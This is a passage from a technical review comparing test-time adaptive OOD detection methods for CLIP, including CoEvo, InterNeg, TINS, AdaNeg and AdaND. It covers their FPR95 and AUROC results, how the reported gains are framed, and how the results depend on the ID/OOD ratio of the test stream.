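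The results in *TTL* (2026) also contradict the idea that images are inherently the better source. TTL learns new text prompts from the test stream by gradient descent, so it can represent outliers that no dictionary word describes. Its adapted text alone had an average FPR95 of 12.46%, compared with 23.64% for OODD, which stores only images, and combining it with OODD lowered the average to 9.19%. Combining text and images gives the best result in both experiments, but which of them contributes more depends on the method.

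### Relative and absolute gains

CoEvo and TANL reduce FPR95 by similar amounts, but their papers report the gains differently. Tang and colleagues report a 45.98% relative reduction for CoEvo, from AdaNeg's 18.92% to 10.22%, or 8.7 percentage points. Zhang, Varma and colleagues say that TANL outperforms the leading method by 7.7%, which is the difference in percentage points between CSP's 17.51% and TANL's 9.81%.

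The gain also depends on the baseline. Tang and colleagues compare against AdaNeg, which they describe as the best negative-label baseline, but CSP has a lower FPR95 in their table. The next table gives both kinds of gain for several baselines.

| Method | Baseline | Baseline FPR95 | Method's FPR95 | Percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoEvo | AdaNeg | 18.92 | 10.22 | 8.70 | 46.0% |
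| CoEvo | CSP | 17.51 | 10.22 | 7.29 | 41.6% |
| TANL | AdaNeg | 18.92 | 9.81 | 9.11 | 48.2% |
| TANL | CSP | 17.51 | 9.81 | 7.70 | 44.0% |
| TANL | NegLabel | 25.40 | 9.81 | 15.59 | 61.4% |

Tang and colleagues' speed comparison lists AdaNeg at 17.10% and CSP at 21.33%, which reverses their order in the main results. It also reports gains of 15.03 and 10.39 percentage points as percentages. With AdaNeg at 17.10%, CoEvo's relative reduction would be 40.2%.

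The claimed 1.33% improvement in AUROC is also relative. AUROC rose 1.29 points, from 96.66% to 97.95%. The relative and absolute gains are nearly equal because the starting AUROC was already close to 100%.

### CoEvo on near-OOD data

The near-OOD results are much weaker. The table gives the averages over SSB-hard and NINCO in percent.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 69.45 | 75.18 |
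| CoEvo, starting from NegLabel's words | 64.64 | 75.37 |
| CSP | 73.14 | 74.88 |
| CoEvo, starting from CSP's labels | 66.88 | 74.65 |
| AdaNeg | 67.51 | 76.70 |
| TANL | 60.06 | 84.53 |

CoEvo hardly changes the AUROC of NegLabel and slightly lowers that of CSP, and AdaNeg has a higher AUROC than either version of CoEvo. However, CoEvo lowers FPR95 by 4.8 points compared with NegLabel and by 6.3 points compared with CSP. On far-OOD data, both versions have a lower FPR95 than AdaNeg (15.24% and 14.47% against 17.31%).

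FPR95 and AUROC can disagree because FPR95 depends on one threshold and AUROC on all of them. Averaging a detector's false positive rate over every share of accepted ID images, from 0% to 100%, gives exactly 100% minus its AUROC. This average is 24.82% for NegLabel and 24.63% for CoEvo. CoEvo's 4.8-point improvement in FPR95 must therefore be limited to a narrow range of thresholds, or CoEvo must do worse than NegLabel at others. The version with CSP's labels has a lower AUROC than CSP, so it must accept more OOD images than CSP at some thresholds.

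Suppose five ID images score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and five OOD images score 0.65, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.40 keeps all the ID images but also accepts three OOD images, so the false positive rate is 60%. If the lowest ID score rises to 0.48 and the highest OOD score rises to 0.75, the threshold can rise to 0.48, and the false positive rate falls to 40%. The AUROC is 84% in both cases, because the lowest-scoring ID image now scores above one more OOD image, but the highest-scoring OOD image also scores above one more ID image.

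CoEvo's image cache could produce this pattern. A weak ID photograph scores higher if the cache holds similar photographs of its class. A near-OOD image that CoEvo misclassifies as ID also raises the scores of similar outliers, as in AdaNeg. Tang and colleagues do not report the scores that would confirm this.

AUROC and FPR95 conflict more in other tests. On the CT scans in the medical test, AdaNeg and TANL differ by less than half a point in AUROC but by 61 points in FPR95. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested two scores with the same trained SwinV2 classifier on their 655 mislabelled ImageNet images. The score with the better FPR95 (73.3% against 75.6%) had a much worse AUROC (67.5% against 77.9%).

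### Why adding the nearest words may not help

The right negative words would help a great deal on near-OOD data. Rozumnyi and colleagues replaced NegLabel's words with the true OOD names and found that FPR95, averaged over eight vision-language models, fell from 62.3% to 22.9% on SSB-hard and from 44.9% to 5.3% on NINCO. CoEvo's rule for finding such words appears to have three weaknesses when the outliers resemble ID classes.

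CoEvo adds nearby words only for images that already look OOD. A foxhound that scores 0.9997 looks like a beagle, so CoEvo adds the five words farthest from it, and "foxhound" does not enter the list. The outliers that are hardest to tell from in-distribution images are therefore the least likely to get a nearby word.

The rule is also most harmful when CoEvo mistakes an ID image for an OOD one. If an unusual photograph of a beagle gets a low score, CoEvo adds to its negative list the five dictionary words that describe it best, such as other words for hunting dogs. These words are the most likely to match other beagles, and they stay on the list.

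Adding "foxhound" as a negative word lowers the scores of real beagles, even when the addition is correct. SSB-hard has 980 classes, many of them close to ImageNet's, so such losses could add up.

TANL shares the first weakness to some extent, because its OOD queue also admits only images with low scores. It handles the other two better. TANL subtracts each word's activation on probable ID images, so a word that matches beagles as well as foxhounds loses rank, and words drop off the list once recent outliers no longer match them. These differences may explain much of the nine-point gap in near-OOD AUROC between TANL and CoEvo. Tang and colleagues' ablation covers only the four-dataset benchmark, so it cannot show whether the added words help or hurt on near-OOD data.

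## InterNeg and TINS: negative text derived from individual images

TANL and CoEvo can only use words in their dictionary. InterNeg (Xu et al., CVPR 2026) and TINS (May 2026) remove that limit. Both take a test image that looks OOD and use gradient descent to find a text embedding that matches it, even if no real phrase has that embedding.

On the four-dataset benchmark, InterNeg has an average FPR95 of 14.04% and TINS has 6.72%, compared with 9.52% for DynProto. Their near-OOD results are weaker, at 65.43% for InterNeg and 57.88% for TINS, though both are lower than AdaNeg's 67.51%. Both methods need a few labelled photographs of every ID class, which NegLabel and AdaNeg do not.

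### A mismatch in how NegLabel uses distance

NegLabel picks negative words by their distance from the ID names but then compares them with images. Xu and colleagues argue that this mismatch lets in words that harm detection. CLIP's training never directly compares two texts, so a word can be far from every ID name and still match ID photographs.

They describe two kinds of error. Sometimes a single negative word matches an image better than the correct name does, as when a photograph of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns. In other cases no single word does, but many weak matches, such as "yellow-banded" and "dwarf golden chinkapin", together outweigh the ID name.

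### Choosing words with a few ID images

InterNeg measures distance from ID photographs instead. For each class i, it averages the embeddings of 16 training images into an image proxy pᵢ. It then computes how far the class name eᵢ lies from that proxy, and how far each candidate word y does:

$$d_i^{\text{base}} = 1-\cos(e_i, p_i), \qquad d_i(y) = 1-\cos(e^y, p_i)$$

A word qualifies only if dᵢ(y) is larger than the base distance for every class. If "beagle" has similarity 0.30 to the average beagle photograph, a word with similarity 0.32 is out, however little it resembles the other 999 classes. This rule should catch many of the subcategories that NegRefine removes with a language model, such as "african daisy". InterNeg ranks the remaining words by their total margin and keeps the top 2,000:

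$$D(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\left(d_i(y) - d_i^{\text{base}}\right)$$

The base distances are the same for every word, so this ranking depends only on a word's average similarity to the 1,000 image proxies. In effect, InterNeg selects the words that least resemble an average ImageNet photograph. Like NegLabel's rule, this makes ID images less likely to match the selected words but does not account for whether OOD images match them.

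### Turning an image into text

During testing, InterNeg adds new text embeddings to this fixed list through a technique called modality inversion:

1. It scores the image against the ID names, the fixed words and any embeddings it has already added. It continues only if the score is below 0.35.
2. It takes the template "a photo of" and appends a few pseudo-words, which are vectors with random starting values in the place where word vectors would go.
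3. The text encoder turns the result into an embedding e. Gradient descent adjusts the pseudo-words, but not the encoder, to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(e, h)$$

where h is the image's embedding.

4. It applies the same test as for dictionary words and discards e if it is too close to any class's image proxy.
5. If more than 2,000 embeddings have accumulated, it drops the one with the smallest total margin D.
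6. It scores the image again with the updated list.

The new embedding acts as a sample-adaptive proxy for the image that produced it and stays on the list for later images. It makes little difference to the original image, which already had a low score.

Xu and colleagues present inversion as a way to avoid comparing images with images, but the difference shrinks as inversion improves. If the loss reached zero, e would equal h, and comparing a later image with e would be the same image-to-image comparison that they criticise in AdaNeg. e stays different from h because the text encoder cannot produce every possible vector.

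The effect of the 0.35 cutoff depends on the temperature, which Xu and colleagues give as 1. At that temperature, 1,000 ID names and 2,000 negative words would give every image a score of about one third, so the cutoff would classify nearly all images as OOD. The reported value presumably leaves out CLIP's usual scaling factor of 100, and including it would make the temperature 0.01.

### What the test images contribute

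Xu and colleagues' ablation separates the effect of better word selection from that of the text InterNeg creates during testing. The table lists percentages averaged over the four-dataset benchmark. "Text distance" means distance from the ID names, and "image distance" means distance from the ID image proxies.

| Fixed words chosen by | Inverted text filtered by | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
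| text distance (NegLabel) | no inverted text | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| image distance | no inverted text | 24.12 | 94.56 |
| text distance | text distance | 20.84 | 95.89 |
| image distance | text distance | 19.99 | 96.22 |
| text distance | image distance | 14.76 | 97.11 |
| image distance | image distance (InterNeg) | 14.04 | 97.43 |

InterNeg's better selection of negative words lowers FPR95 by 1.3 points without the inverted text and by 0.7 points with it. Adding the inverted text at test time lowers FPR95 by about ten points with either word list. On far-OOD data, InterNeg's results therefore support adaptation rather than better fixed words.

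The comparison slightly understates the benefit of InterNeg's selection rule, because NegLabel's 25.40% comes from 10,000 words. With 2,000 words, Jiang and colleagues measured 30.42%. InterNeg's rule improves results with a short list, but NegLabel had already gained most of that improvement by using a longer one. The mismatch that Xu and colleagues diagnosed seems to be a small part of the problem with fixed words. CSP's fixed list, which adds broad phrases, reaches 17.51% without any ID images.

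More than half of the ten-point gain from the test-time part depends on the labelled ID photographs. With a filter based on text distance, the inverted text lowers FPR95 by four to five points. Switching to the image-based filter, which needs those photographs, lowers it by another six.

In a separate test, InterNeg beat the previous methods with four labelled images per class, but not with one. Xu and colleagues still call it zero-shot because it trains nothing on these images. They point out that anyone deploying a detector can usually get a few photographs of the classes it should recognise. That seems reasonable, but using these photographs makes the comparison with AdaNeg less even, because AdaNeg has none.

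### InterNeg on the OpenOOD benchmark

The ablation covers only far-OOD data, so it cannot show what drives the near-OOD results. The next table compares InterNeg and AdaNeg results, in percent. The AdaNeg figures for individual datasets come from Hu and colleagues.

| OOD data | AdaNeg FPR95 | AdaNeg AUROC | InterNeg FPR95 | InterNeg AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 74.91 | 75.11 | 69.96 | 80.24 |
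| NINCO | 60.10 | 78.30 | 60.90 | 84.16 |
| Near-OOD average | 67.51 | 76.70 | 65.43 | 82.20 |
| iNaturalist | 0.72 | 99.72 | 0.40 | 99.71 |
| Textures | 21.40 | 95.71 | 18.17 | 96.74 |
| OpenImage-O | 29.81 | 93.87 | 32.30 | 93.69 |
| Far-OOD average | 17.31 | 96.43 | 16.96 | 96.71 |

InterNeg ranks near-OOD images much better than AdaNeg but accepts almost as many of them at the usual threshold. With CIFAR-100 as ID, InterNeg's near-OOD AUROC is also slightly higher than AdaNeg's (85.45% against 84.60%), but its FPR95 is worse (62.54% against 59.07%).

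InterNeg's rule for keeping embeddings may hurt its performance on near-OOD data. Once the list is full, InterNeg drops the embeddings that most resemble ID photographs, which are the ones most likely to describe an unlisted dog breed. Among the far-OOD datasets, InterNeg loses its lead over AdaNeg on OpenImage-O, where TANL also had trouble, probably because the photographs there have little in common.

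### How TINS keeps learned text away from ID images

TINS starts from InterNeg's design, including its 2,000 fixed words, 16 images per class and filter. The main change in TINS addresses hard ID contamination, in which low-scoring ID images enter the process by mistake.

For each image with a score below 0.3, TINS learns a single pseudo-word with a penalty in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1-\cos(t,v) + \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1+\cos(t,\mu_c)\right)$$

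Here t is the learned text embedding, v is the image's embedding, μ_c is the average image of ID class c, and λ is 0.3. The first part pulls t towards the image, and the sum pushes t away from the ID classes.

Since all the vectors have length 1, the loss can be rewritten with a single average m of the C class vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 + \lambda - t\cdot(v - \lambda m)$$

The penalty is therefore the same as subtracting 30% of the average ID image from the test image and inverting the result. This makes sense because all of CLIP's image embeddings have much in common, whatever the images show.

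Suppose an outlier and an unrelated ID photograph have similarity 0.49, entirely because of what all images share, and that m has length 0.8 in that shared direction. If the text encoder could produce any vector, plain inversion would give a text with similarity 1 to the outlier and 0.49 to the ID photograph. The penalty would lower the first similarity only slightly, to 0.98, and the second much more, to 0.38.

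The same calculation suggests that the penalty helps less with near-OOD images. A foxhound resembles beagles because of features that only a minority of the 1,000 classes share, and those features largely cancel out in the average. Only the filter handles each class separately, and it can reject the text made from a foxhound but not improve it.

TINS also improves on a random starting point by beginning with whichever of its fixed negative words has the lowest loss for the image. The average FPR95 is 21.80% with no optimisation steps, when the text is still this starting word, and 6.66% with 40 steps. Most of the gain therefore comes from learned text that is not a dictionary word. The optimisation reduces speed from 263 to 105 images per second on an Nvidia RTX 4090 and needs about 2 GB of extra memory.

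### Grouped scoring and the buffer

Every embedding that TINS adds enlarges the denominator of a NegLabel-style score, so the same ID image scores lower if it arrives later, even though the threshold is the same. TINS replaces the sum over the negative embeddings with their average, multiplied by the number of ID classes. It also groups the fixed and learned embeddings, as NegLabel does with its words.

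TINS shuffles the embeddings before grouping them. Suppose 2,000 fixed words are followed by 2,000 learned embeddings, and the list is split into five groups of 800. Without shuffling, the first two groups would contain only fixed words. An outlier that matches only learned text would score close to 1 in both, so its average score could not fall much below 0.4. Shuffling puts learned text in every group, so the outlier can score low in all of them.

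TINS stores up to 2,000 learned embeddings in a bank. When the bank is full, TINS keeps the embeddings that least resemble the ID classes and moves the others to a buffer that does not affect the scores. When the buffer reaches 2,000, TINS adds the better half to the bank, draws 2,000 embeddings at random from the combined set to form the new bank, and empties the buffer. The random draw stops the bank from permanently holding only one narrow kind of outlier.

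The table lists the average FPR95 on the four-dataset benchmark, in percent, as TINS gains each component.

| Groups | Shuffling | Penalty | Buffer | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | 44.32 |
| yes | no | no | no | 24.00 |
| yes | no | yes | no | 18.30 |
| yes | yes | no | no | 9.87 |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 6.68 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 6.72 |

Grouping and shuffling account for most of the improvement. With both in place, the penalty that gives TINS its name lowers FPR95 by 3.2 points. The buffer makes no difference here, as expected, since it is meant for streams whose outliers change over time.

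The first row, with an FPR95 of 44.32%, is hard to reconcile with InterNeg, which also uses plain inversion and no groups but reaches 14.04%. The fixed words alone reached 24.12% in Xu and colleagues' test, so the learned text in the first row makes detection much worse. The number of pseudo-words, the starting point or the number of steps might explain the difference from InterNeg, but *TINS* does not discuss it. The ablation shows which parts matter within TINS, but it does not explain the 7.3-point gain over InterNeg.

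### Where TINS improves on InterNeg

About half of that gain comes from Places, where FPR95 falls from 27.11% to 12.73%. On Textures it falls from 21.85% to 10.09%, and on SUN and iNaturalist it falls by three points or less. As with ANTS, part of the gain on Places probably comes from learning what its photographs look like in general and rejecting even those that show a known object.

The results on sketches may have a similar cause. With sketches of the ImageNet classes as ID and the usual photographs as OOD, TINS has an average FPR95 of 2.03%, compared with 15.66% for InterNeg and 27.42% for NegLabel. Both InterNeg and TINS use four sketches per class as ID examples in this test. Text learned from the outliers can then separate them from the sketches just by describing them as photographs, regardless of what the images show.

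On the OpenOOD benchmark, TINS lowers far-OOD FPR95 from InterNeg's 16.96% to 12.99%. But its FPR95 on OpenImage-O is 28.68%, no better than the 28.62% that *NegRefine* reports for NegLabel's fixed words.

On near-OOD data, TINS lowers FPR95 from 65.43% to 57.88% but raises AUROC only from 82.20% to 82.65%. LAPT, which does not adapt at test time, gets almost the same results (58.94% and 82.63%), so these results are weak evidence that near-OOD detection needs the test stream.

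The evidence is stronger with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, where TINS lowers near-OOD FPR95 from InterNeg's 62.54% to 33.44%. Most of the improvement comes from Tiny ImageNet, where TINS accepts 15.57% of images as ID, compared with InterNeg's 64.99%. TINS still accepts 51.32% of images from CIFAR-10, the other near-OOD set.

### The objection that text is the wrong kind of proxy

InterNeg and TINS change the negative text but not the ID names. Hu and colleagues argue that this cannot solve the problem because text embeddings are the wrong proxies for image classes. Earlier, *Mitigating the Modality Gap* (2025) made the related argument that an OOD image can lie close to an ID name simply because of the modality gap. It found that adding average ID images to the text proxies improved MCM on ImageNet-100.

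The weighted combination of labelled images that Hu and colleagues derive as the best proxy w for class y has the form

$$w_y \propto \sum_{i\,\in\,y}(1-\pi_{iy})\,z_i \;-\; \sum_{i\,\notin\,y}\pi_{iy}\,z_i$$

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, and π_iy is its softmax probability for class y. A beagle photograph with a probability of 0.99 for "beagle" contributes almost nothing to the proxy, while one with a probability of 0.40 contributes a lot. A photograph of another dog with a probability of 0.30 for "beagle" pushes the proxy away from its embedding. The best proxy is therefore built mainly from difficult images, which may be why Hu and colleagues' updates work better than AdaNeg's averages.

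The lower bound in Hu and colleagues' theorem on the modality gap comes entirely from the part of a text embedding that lies outside the subspace spanned by the images. That part is at right angles to every image, so it affects similarity only by shortening the part inside the subspace. If a fifth of the squared length of every text embedding lay outside, all the similarities would shrink by the same factor of 0.89. That is equivalent to raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.011, which would hardly change the ranking of images. The theorem proves that text and image proxies differ, but this difference need not harm detection. Text embeddings could still point in the wrong direction within the subspace, which the theorem does not address.

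### What the online update does

At test time, CLIP's softmax shares take the place of the correct labels. When the n-th probable ID image z arrives, each ID proxy moves by

$$w_y \leftarrow \mathrm{normalise}\!\left(w_y + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\,(p_y - \pi_y)\,z\right)$$

Here p_y is the share that the original text embeddings give to class y, and π_y is the share that the current proxies give it.

The labels p_y come from the text embeddings that the method is supposed to correct. If the shares p_y and π_y used the same temperature, they would be equal at the start, and no proxy would ever move. Hu and colleagues compute p_y at a temperature of 0.01 and π_y at 0.05, so the proxies do move.

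If an image has similarity 0.30 to its class name and 0.15 to the other 999, then p_y is 0.9997 and π_y is only 0.02. The first such image adds nearly twice its own vector to the proxy, which becomes mostly an image vector. By the 10,000th ID image, the step is a hundred times smaller.

The update thus makes the proxies resemble images and sharpens the distinctions CLIP already makes between classes. It does not produce the theorem's ideal proxies, which depend on correct labels. Hu and colleagues also prove that the updates converge, but their proof assumes that rescaling two vectors to length 1 never moves them further apart. This assumption can fail for vectors shorter than 1, which the update produces when it pushes a proxy away from an image.

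### Testing the objection against text-only methods

If adapting only the negatives could not work, methods that keep the ID names as ID proxies should do clearly worse than Hu and colleagues' method. The table compares their results, in percent, with ImageNet-1k as the ID set.

| Method | ID proxies | Four-dataset FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
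| InterNeg | names | 14.04 | 16.96 | 65.43 | 82.20 |
| ANTS | names | 11.20 | 15.38 | 60.98 | 82.15 |
| TANL | names | 9.81 | 17.21 | 60.06 | 84.53 |
| TINS | names | 6.72 | 12.99 | 57.88 | 82.65 |
| AdaNeg | names and stored images | 18.92 | 17.31 | 67.51 | 76.70 |
| Online prototype learning (Hu and colleagues) | updated from images | 12.79 | 13.22 | 52.86 | 85.80 |

The objection does not hold for far-OOD data. ANTS and TINS both leave the ID names unchanged. ANTS uses text alone and has a lower FPR95 than online prototype learning on the four-dataset benchmark, although its far-OOD result on OpenOOD is two points worse. Compared with online prototype learning, TINS has a slightly lower FPR95 on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets and about half the FPR95 on the four-dataset benchmark.

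The near-OOD results are more favourable to Hu and colleagues, whose method has an FPR95 five points lower than TINS and eight points lower than *ANTS* reports. DynProto, which builds its ID proxies from labelled training images, does better still, at 44.28%. ID proxies plausibly matter most here, since a foxhound and a beagle may be almost equally similar to the word "beagle", while a proxy made from beagle photographs could capture differences that the name does not.

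However, image-based ID proxies are not enough by themselves. AdaNeg also has them and is the worst method in the table on near-OOD data. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that updates only the ID proxies and uses no negatives. Its average FPR95 on the four-dataset benchmark was 30.48%, better than MCM's 43.93% but worse than the 25.40% that NegLabel reaches with unchanged ID names and a fixed word list. On Places, the ID-only version had a lower AUROC than MCM (88.61% against 90.31%).

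Hu and colleagues did not test their full method with the ID names frozen and only the OOD proxies changing, which would show how much of the near-OOD gain comes from the ID side. CIFAR-100 provides an indirect check, since text probably fits its images poorly. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, TINS keeps the ID names and has a near-OOD FPR95 of 33.44%, compared with 45.70% for online prototype learning, but its AUROC is one point lower (88.36% against 89.36%).

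## How the gains depend on the mix and order of test images

Unlike a static method, an adaptive method learns from unlabelled test images, so its results depend on which images arrive and in what proportions. In a test by Zhang and Zhang, AdaNeg's FPR95 was less than half of NegLabel's when ID and OOD images were equally common. With 1,000 ID images for every OOD image, AdaNeg did worse than NegLabel.

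### What the test stream is worth

Unlabelled test images show what the current outliers look like and how the ID classes appear under current conditions (as sketches, for instance). They also show how the scores are distributed, so a method can place its threshold between a low-scoring group and a high-scoring one.

*Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdaND, a detector that uses only the ID names and the test stream, with no negative labels. AdaND first sorts images using MCM's score and an automatic threshold like TANL's. It then uses the results as provisional labels to train a single linear layer on CLIP's image vectors. After ten training steps, the layer's output replaces MCM's decisions.

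With ImageNet-1k as ID, AdaND's average FPR95 on the four-dataset benchmark was 16.00%, compared with 42.74% for MCM, 25.40% for NegLabel and 17.51% for CSP. On far-OOD data, using a stream of test images can therefore work better than using thousands of well-chosen negative labels.

Adapting to the test stream helps much less on near-OOD data. Zhu and colleagues, who developed Dual Distribution Estimation (DDE), report a near-OOD FPR95 of 69.07% for AdaND, compared with 79.02% for MCM and 68.18% for NegLabel. AdaND learns from MCM's predictions, which are least reliable when outliers resemble ID classes.

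### When the comparison with static methods is fair

Learning from the stream is legitimate if the deployed system would receive similar images and each score depends only on images that have already arrived. A wildlife camera that takes thousands of pictures in one forest meets both conditions. A service that receives a few unrelated photographs a day has much less to learn from.

The benchmarks also give adaptive methods help that they might not get in deployment. AdaNeg starts with an empty memory for each OOD dataset, ANTS follows the same test-time setting, and CoEvo starts each test set with its initial words and caches. The tests of AdaND and DDE also pair ID images with one OOD dataset at a time. Published results for TANL, InterNeg and TINS list each OOD dataset separately, which is consistent with this procedure but does not confirm it. A deployed system gets no signal when the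 kind of outlier changes, so it could not tell when to reset.

The proportions of ID and OOD test images are also favourable. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the mix ranges from about one ID image per OOD image for SSB-hard to about nine for Textures. OOD images could be far rarer in practice.

FPR95 also relies on a threshold that researchers set using the true labels after the whole stream has passed. With a static detector, a user can set the threshold in advance on known ID images, and it stays valid because an image's score never changes. With an adaptive detector, the same image can score differently as the memory fills. Suppose a beagle photograph has a NegLabel score of 0.90, and its image-based score rises from 0.50 early in the stream to 0.90 later. AdaNeg adds a tenth of the image-based score, so the total rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and a threshold of 0.96 would reject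 the photograph early in the stream but accept it later.

### Results when each decision counts immediately

Research on noisy test-time adaptation, in which "noisy" images are OOD images, avoids this problem by judging each decision when the method makes it. ID accuracy is the share of ID images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. OOD accuracy is the share of OOD images that it rejects. The third measure is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only if both are high.

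Zhu and colleagues compared several methods in this way with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. "Frozen CLIP" in the table is MCM's score with the automatic threshold. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four-dataset benchmark for far-OOD and over SSB-hard and NINCO for near-OOD.

| Method | Far: ID accuracy | Far: OOD accuracy | Far: harmonic mean | Near: ID accuracy | Near: OOD accuracy | Near: harmonic mean |
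|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 53.38 | 82.38 | 64.77 | 50.52 | 65.25 | 56.83 |
| OODD | 59.83 | 86.78 | 70.65 | 57.97 | 42.40 | 48.96 |
| AdaNeg | 61.48 | 90.26 | 73.06 | 53.42 | 60.90 | 56.87 |
| AdaND | 62.24 | 88.67 | 73.09 | 61.14 | 42.30 | 48.24 |
| DDE | 65.55 | 92.94 | 76.79 | 60.26 | 67.27 | 63.40 |

On far-OOD data, every adaptive method beats frozen CLIP by more than five points. On near-OOD data, AdaNeg does no better than frozen CLIP, and OODD and AdaND do about eight points worse because they accept more than half of the outliers. AdaNeg's lack of improvement is surprising because its near-OOD AUROC is much higher than MCM's (76.70% against 60.11%), though the position of the threshold may explain part of it. The comparison omits NegLabel, so it does not show how much AdaNeg's own memory contributes.

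DDE is the only method in the table with a clear near-OOD gain. Like TANL, it selects negative words that match probable outliers more closely than probable ID images. It also models each ID class with two Gaussian distributions of image vectors, one for images whose closest match is that class and one for images whose second-closest match is that class. An image's score for a class rises with its fit to the first distribution and falls with its fit to the second. On SUN, using only the selected words raised OOD accuracy from 83.96% to 95.99%, and using only the two distributions raised ID accuracy from 53.43% to 62.69%.

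### AdaNeg with rare outliers

Zhang and Zhang mixed ImageNet photographs with SUN scenes in six proportions. They drew the ID images from ImageNet's training set because the most lopsided mixes need its 1.28 million images. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| ID images : OOD images | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with adaptive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 22.42 | 21.00 | 20.50 |
| 1:10 | 21.11 | 12.49 | 12.22 |
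| 1:1 | 20.99 | 9.81 | 9.73 |
| 10:1 | 20.92 | 15.61 | 12.98 |
| 100:1 | 21.48 | 20.71 | 15.61 |
| 1000:1 | 23.69 | 26.28 | 18.43 |

AdaNeg beats NegLabel by 11.2 points on an even mix but by only 0.8 at 100:1, and it trails by 2.6 points at 1000:1. NegLabel's scores do not depend on the stream, so its results vary only because the samples differ.

Zhang and Zhang traced the loss to ID images that enter the OOD part of the memory. AdaNeg stores an image as OOD if it scores below 0.25. If 2% of ID images and 90% of OOD images score below that cutoff, an even mix means that about 2% of the images stored as OOD are really ID. With 100 ID images for every OOD image, two ID images are stored as OOD for every 0.9 OOD images, so 69% of the images stored as OOD are ID. At 1000:1, the share is 96%. The memory then penalises ID images that look like the wrongly stored ones. The damage is limited because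 the image-based score has a weight of only 0.1.

When most test images are outliers, the main error is filing outliers as ID. If a tenth of the 40,000 scenes in the 1:100 mix scored at least 0.75, AdaNeg would file 4,000 of them as ID, alongside at most 400 real ID images. That may be why its gain in this mix is only 1.4 points.

The repair, which Zhang and Zhang call AdaGap, adjusts the cutoffs to the estimated mix. AdaNeg keeps its latest 10,000 ID and OOD decisions and computes the share r that were ID. The cutoffs then become

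$$\text{OOD cutoff} = 0.5\,\bigl(1-\max(0.5,\,r)\bigr), \qquad \text{ID cutoff} = 0.5+0.5\,\max(0.5,\,1-r)$$

With r = 0.5, the thresholds are the usual 0.25 and 0.75. With r = 0.98, an image must score below 0.01 to enter the OOD part of the memory. If only 0.05% of ID images but 70% of outliers score that low, the share of ID images among those stored as OOD falls from 96% to 42% when ID images outnumber outliers 1000 to 1.

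AdaGap lowers FPR95 at 1000:1 from 26.28% to 18.43%, 5.3 points below NegLabel's. It helps little at 1:100, probably because the scenes that NegLabel misclassifies as ID often score high enough to pass the stricter ID cutoff too.

SUN is also a favourable test for AdaGap because many of its images have scores close to zero. Few near-OOD images score below 0.01, so AdaNeg would store hardly any of them, and AdaNeg's near-OOD gain was already small. Zhang and Zhang did not run the ratio test on near-OOD data, where NegLabel misclassifies more images.

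### CoEvo's rerun and the 100-image sample

Tang and colleagues repeated the ratio test with smaller samples and added CSP and CoEvo. In the first three rows, they paired 10,000 SUN images with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ImageNet images. In the last two, they paired 10,000 ImageNet images with 1,000 and 100 SUN images. CoEvo starts from NegLabel's words in this test. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

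| ID images : OOD images | NegLabel | CSP | AdaNeg | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 23.00 | 20.00 | 28.00 | 17.00 |
| 1:10 | 20.50 | 18.00 | 14.00 | 6.70 |
| 1:1 | 21.55 | 16.78 | 8.01 | 5.27 |
| 10:1 | 25.92 | 19.50 | 10.08 | 5.76 |
| 100:1 | 19.69 | 17.95 | 17.40 | 14.77 |

At 1:100, AdaNeg is five points worse than NegLabel here, although Zhang and Zhang found it slightly better. The small sample can explain the disagreement. With 100 ID images, the five lowest-scoring ones determine the 95% threshold, so one unusual photograph can shift the result. Zhang and Zhang used 400 ID images, which is still few.

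The mix may also affect the reported percentages more directly. All the figures at 1:100 are whole numbers, which would be unlikely for shares of 10,000 SUN images but is inevitable for shares of 100 ImageNet images. The evaluation may therefore have measured the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. If so, AdaNeg's loss at this ratio is a difference of only five ImageNet images.

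CoEvo has the lowest FPR95 at every ratio, but its lead over NegLabel also shrinks at the extremes, from 16.3 points for an even mix to 6.0 at 1:100 and 4.9 at 100:1. CSP, which never adapts, nearly ties AdaNeg at 100:1 and beats it at 1:100. Tang and colleagues did not test 1000:1, the ratio at which AdaNeg fell behind NegLabel. DynProto also fell behind NegLabel in its own test with very rare outliers.

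### Streams with no outliers at all

AUROC and FPR95 need both ID and OOD images, so the standard benchmarks cannot test a stream that contains only ID images. Cao and colleagues tested this case using ID accuracy. The table shows percentages for ImageNet-1k, with the mixed streams averaged over the four-dataset benchmark. The first row uses MCM's score with the automatic threshold.

| Trained detector | Injected noise images | ID accuracy, no outliers | ID accuracy, mixed stream | OOD accuracy, mixed stream |
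|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 47.68 | 53.38 | 82.38 |
| no | yes | 50.07 | 53.95 | 81.65 |
| yes | no | 37.54 | 60.64 | 91.73 |
| yes | yes | 63.96 | 62.24 | 88.67 |

When the test images include no outliers, the trained detector's accuracy falls to 37.54%, compared with about 66% for CLIP when it classifies every image. The automatic threshold always splits the scores into two groups, even if all the images are ID. The detector then treats the lower-scoring images as outliers and learns to reject others like them.

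AdaND solves this by adding an image of random (Gaussian) noise after every eight test images. The noise images form a real low-scoring group, so the threshold settles between them and the ID images. Accuracy on the clean stream recovers to 63.96%, while OOD accuracy on mixed streams falls by about three points. Other kinds of noise also worked.

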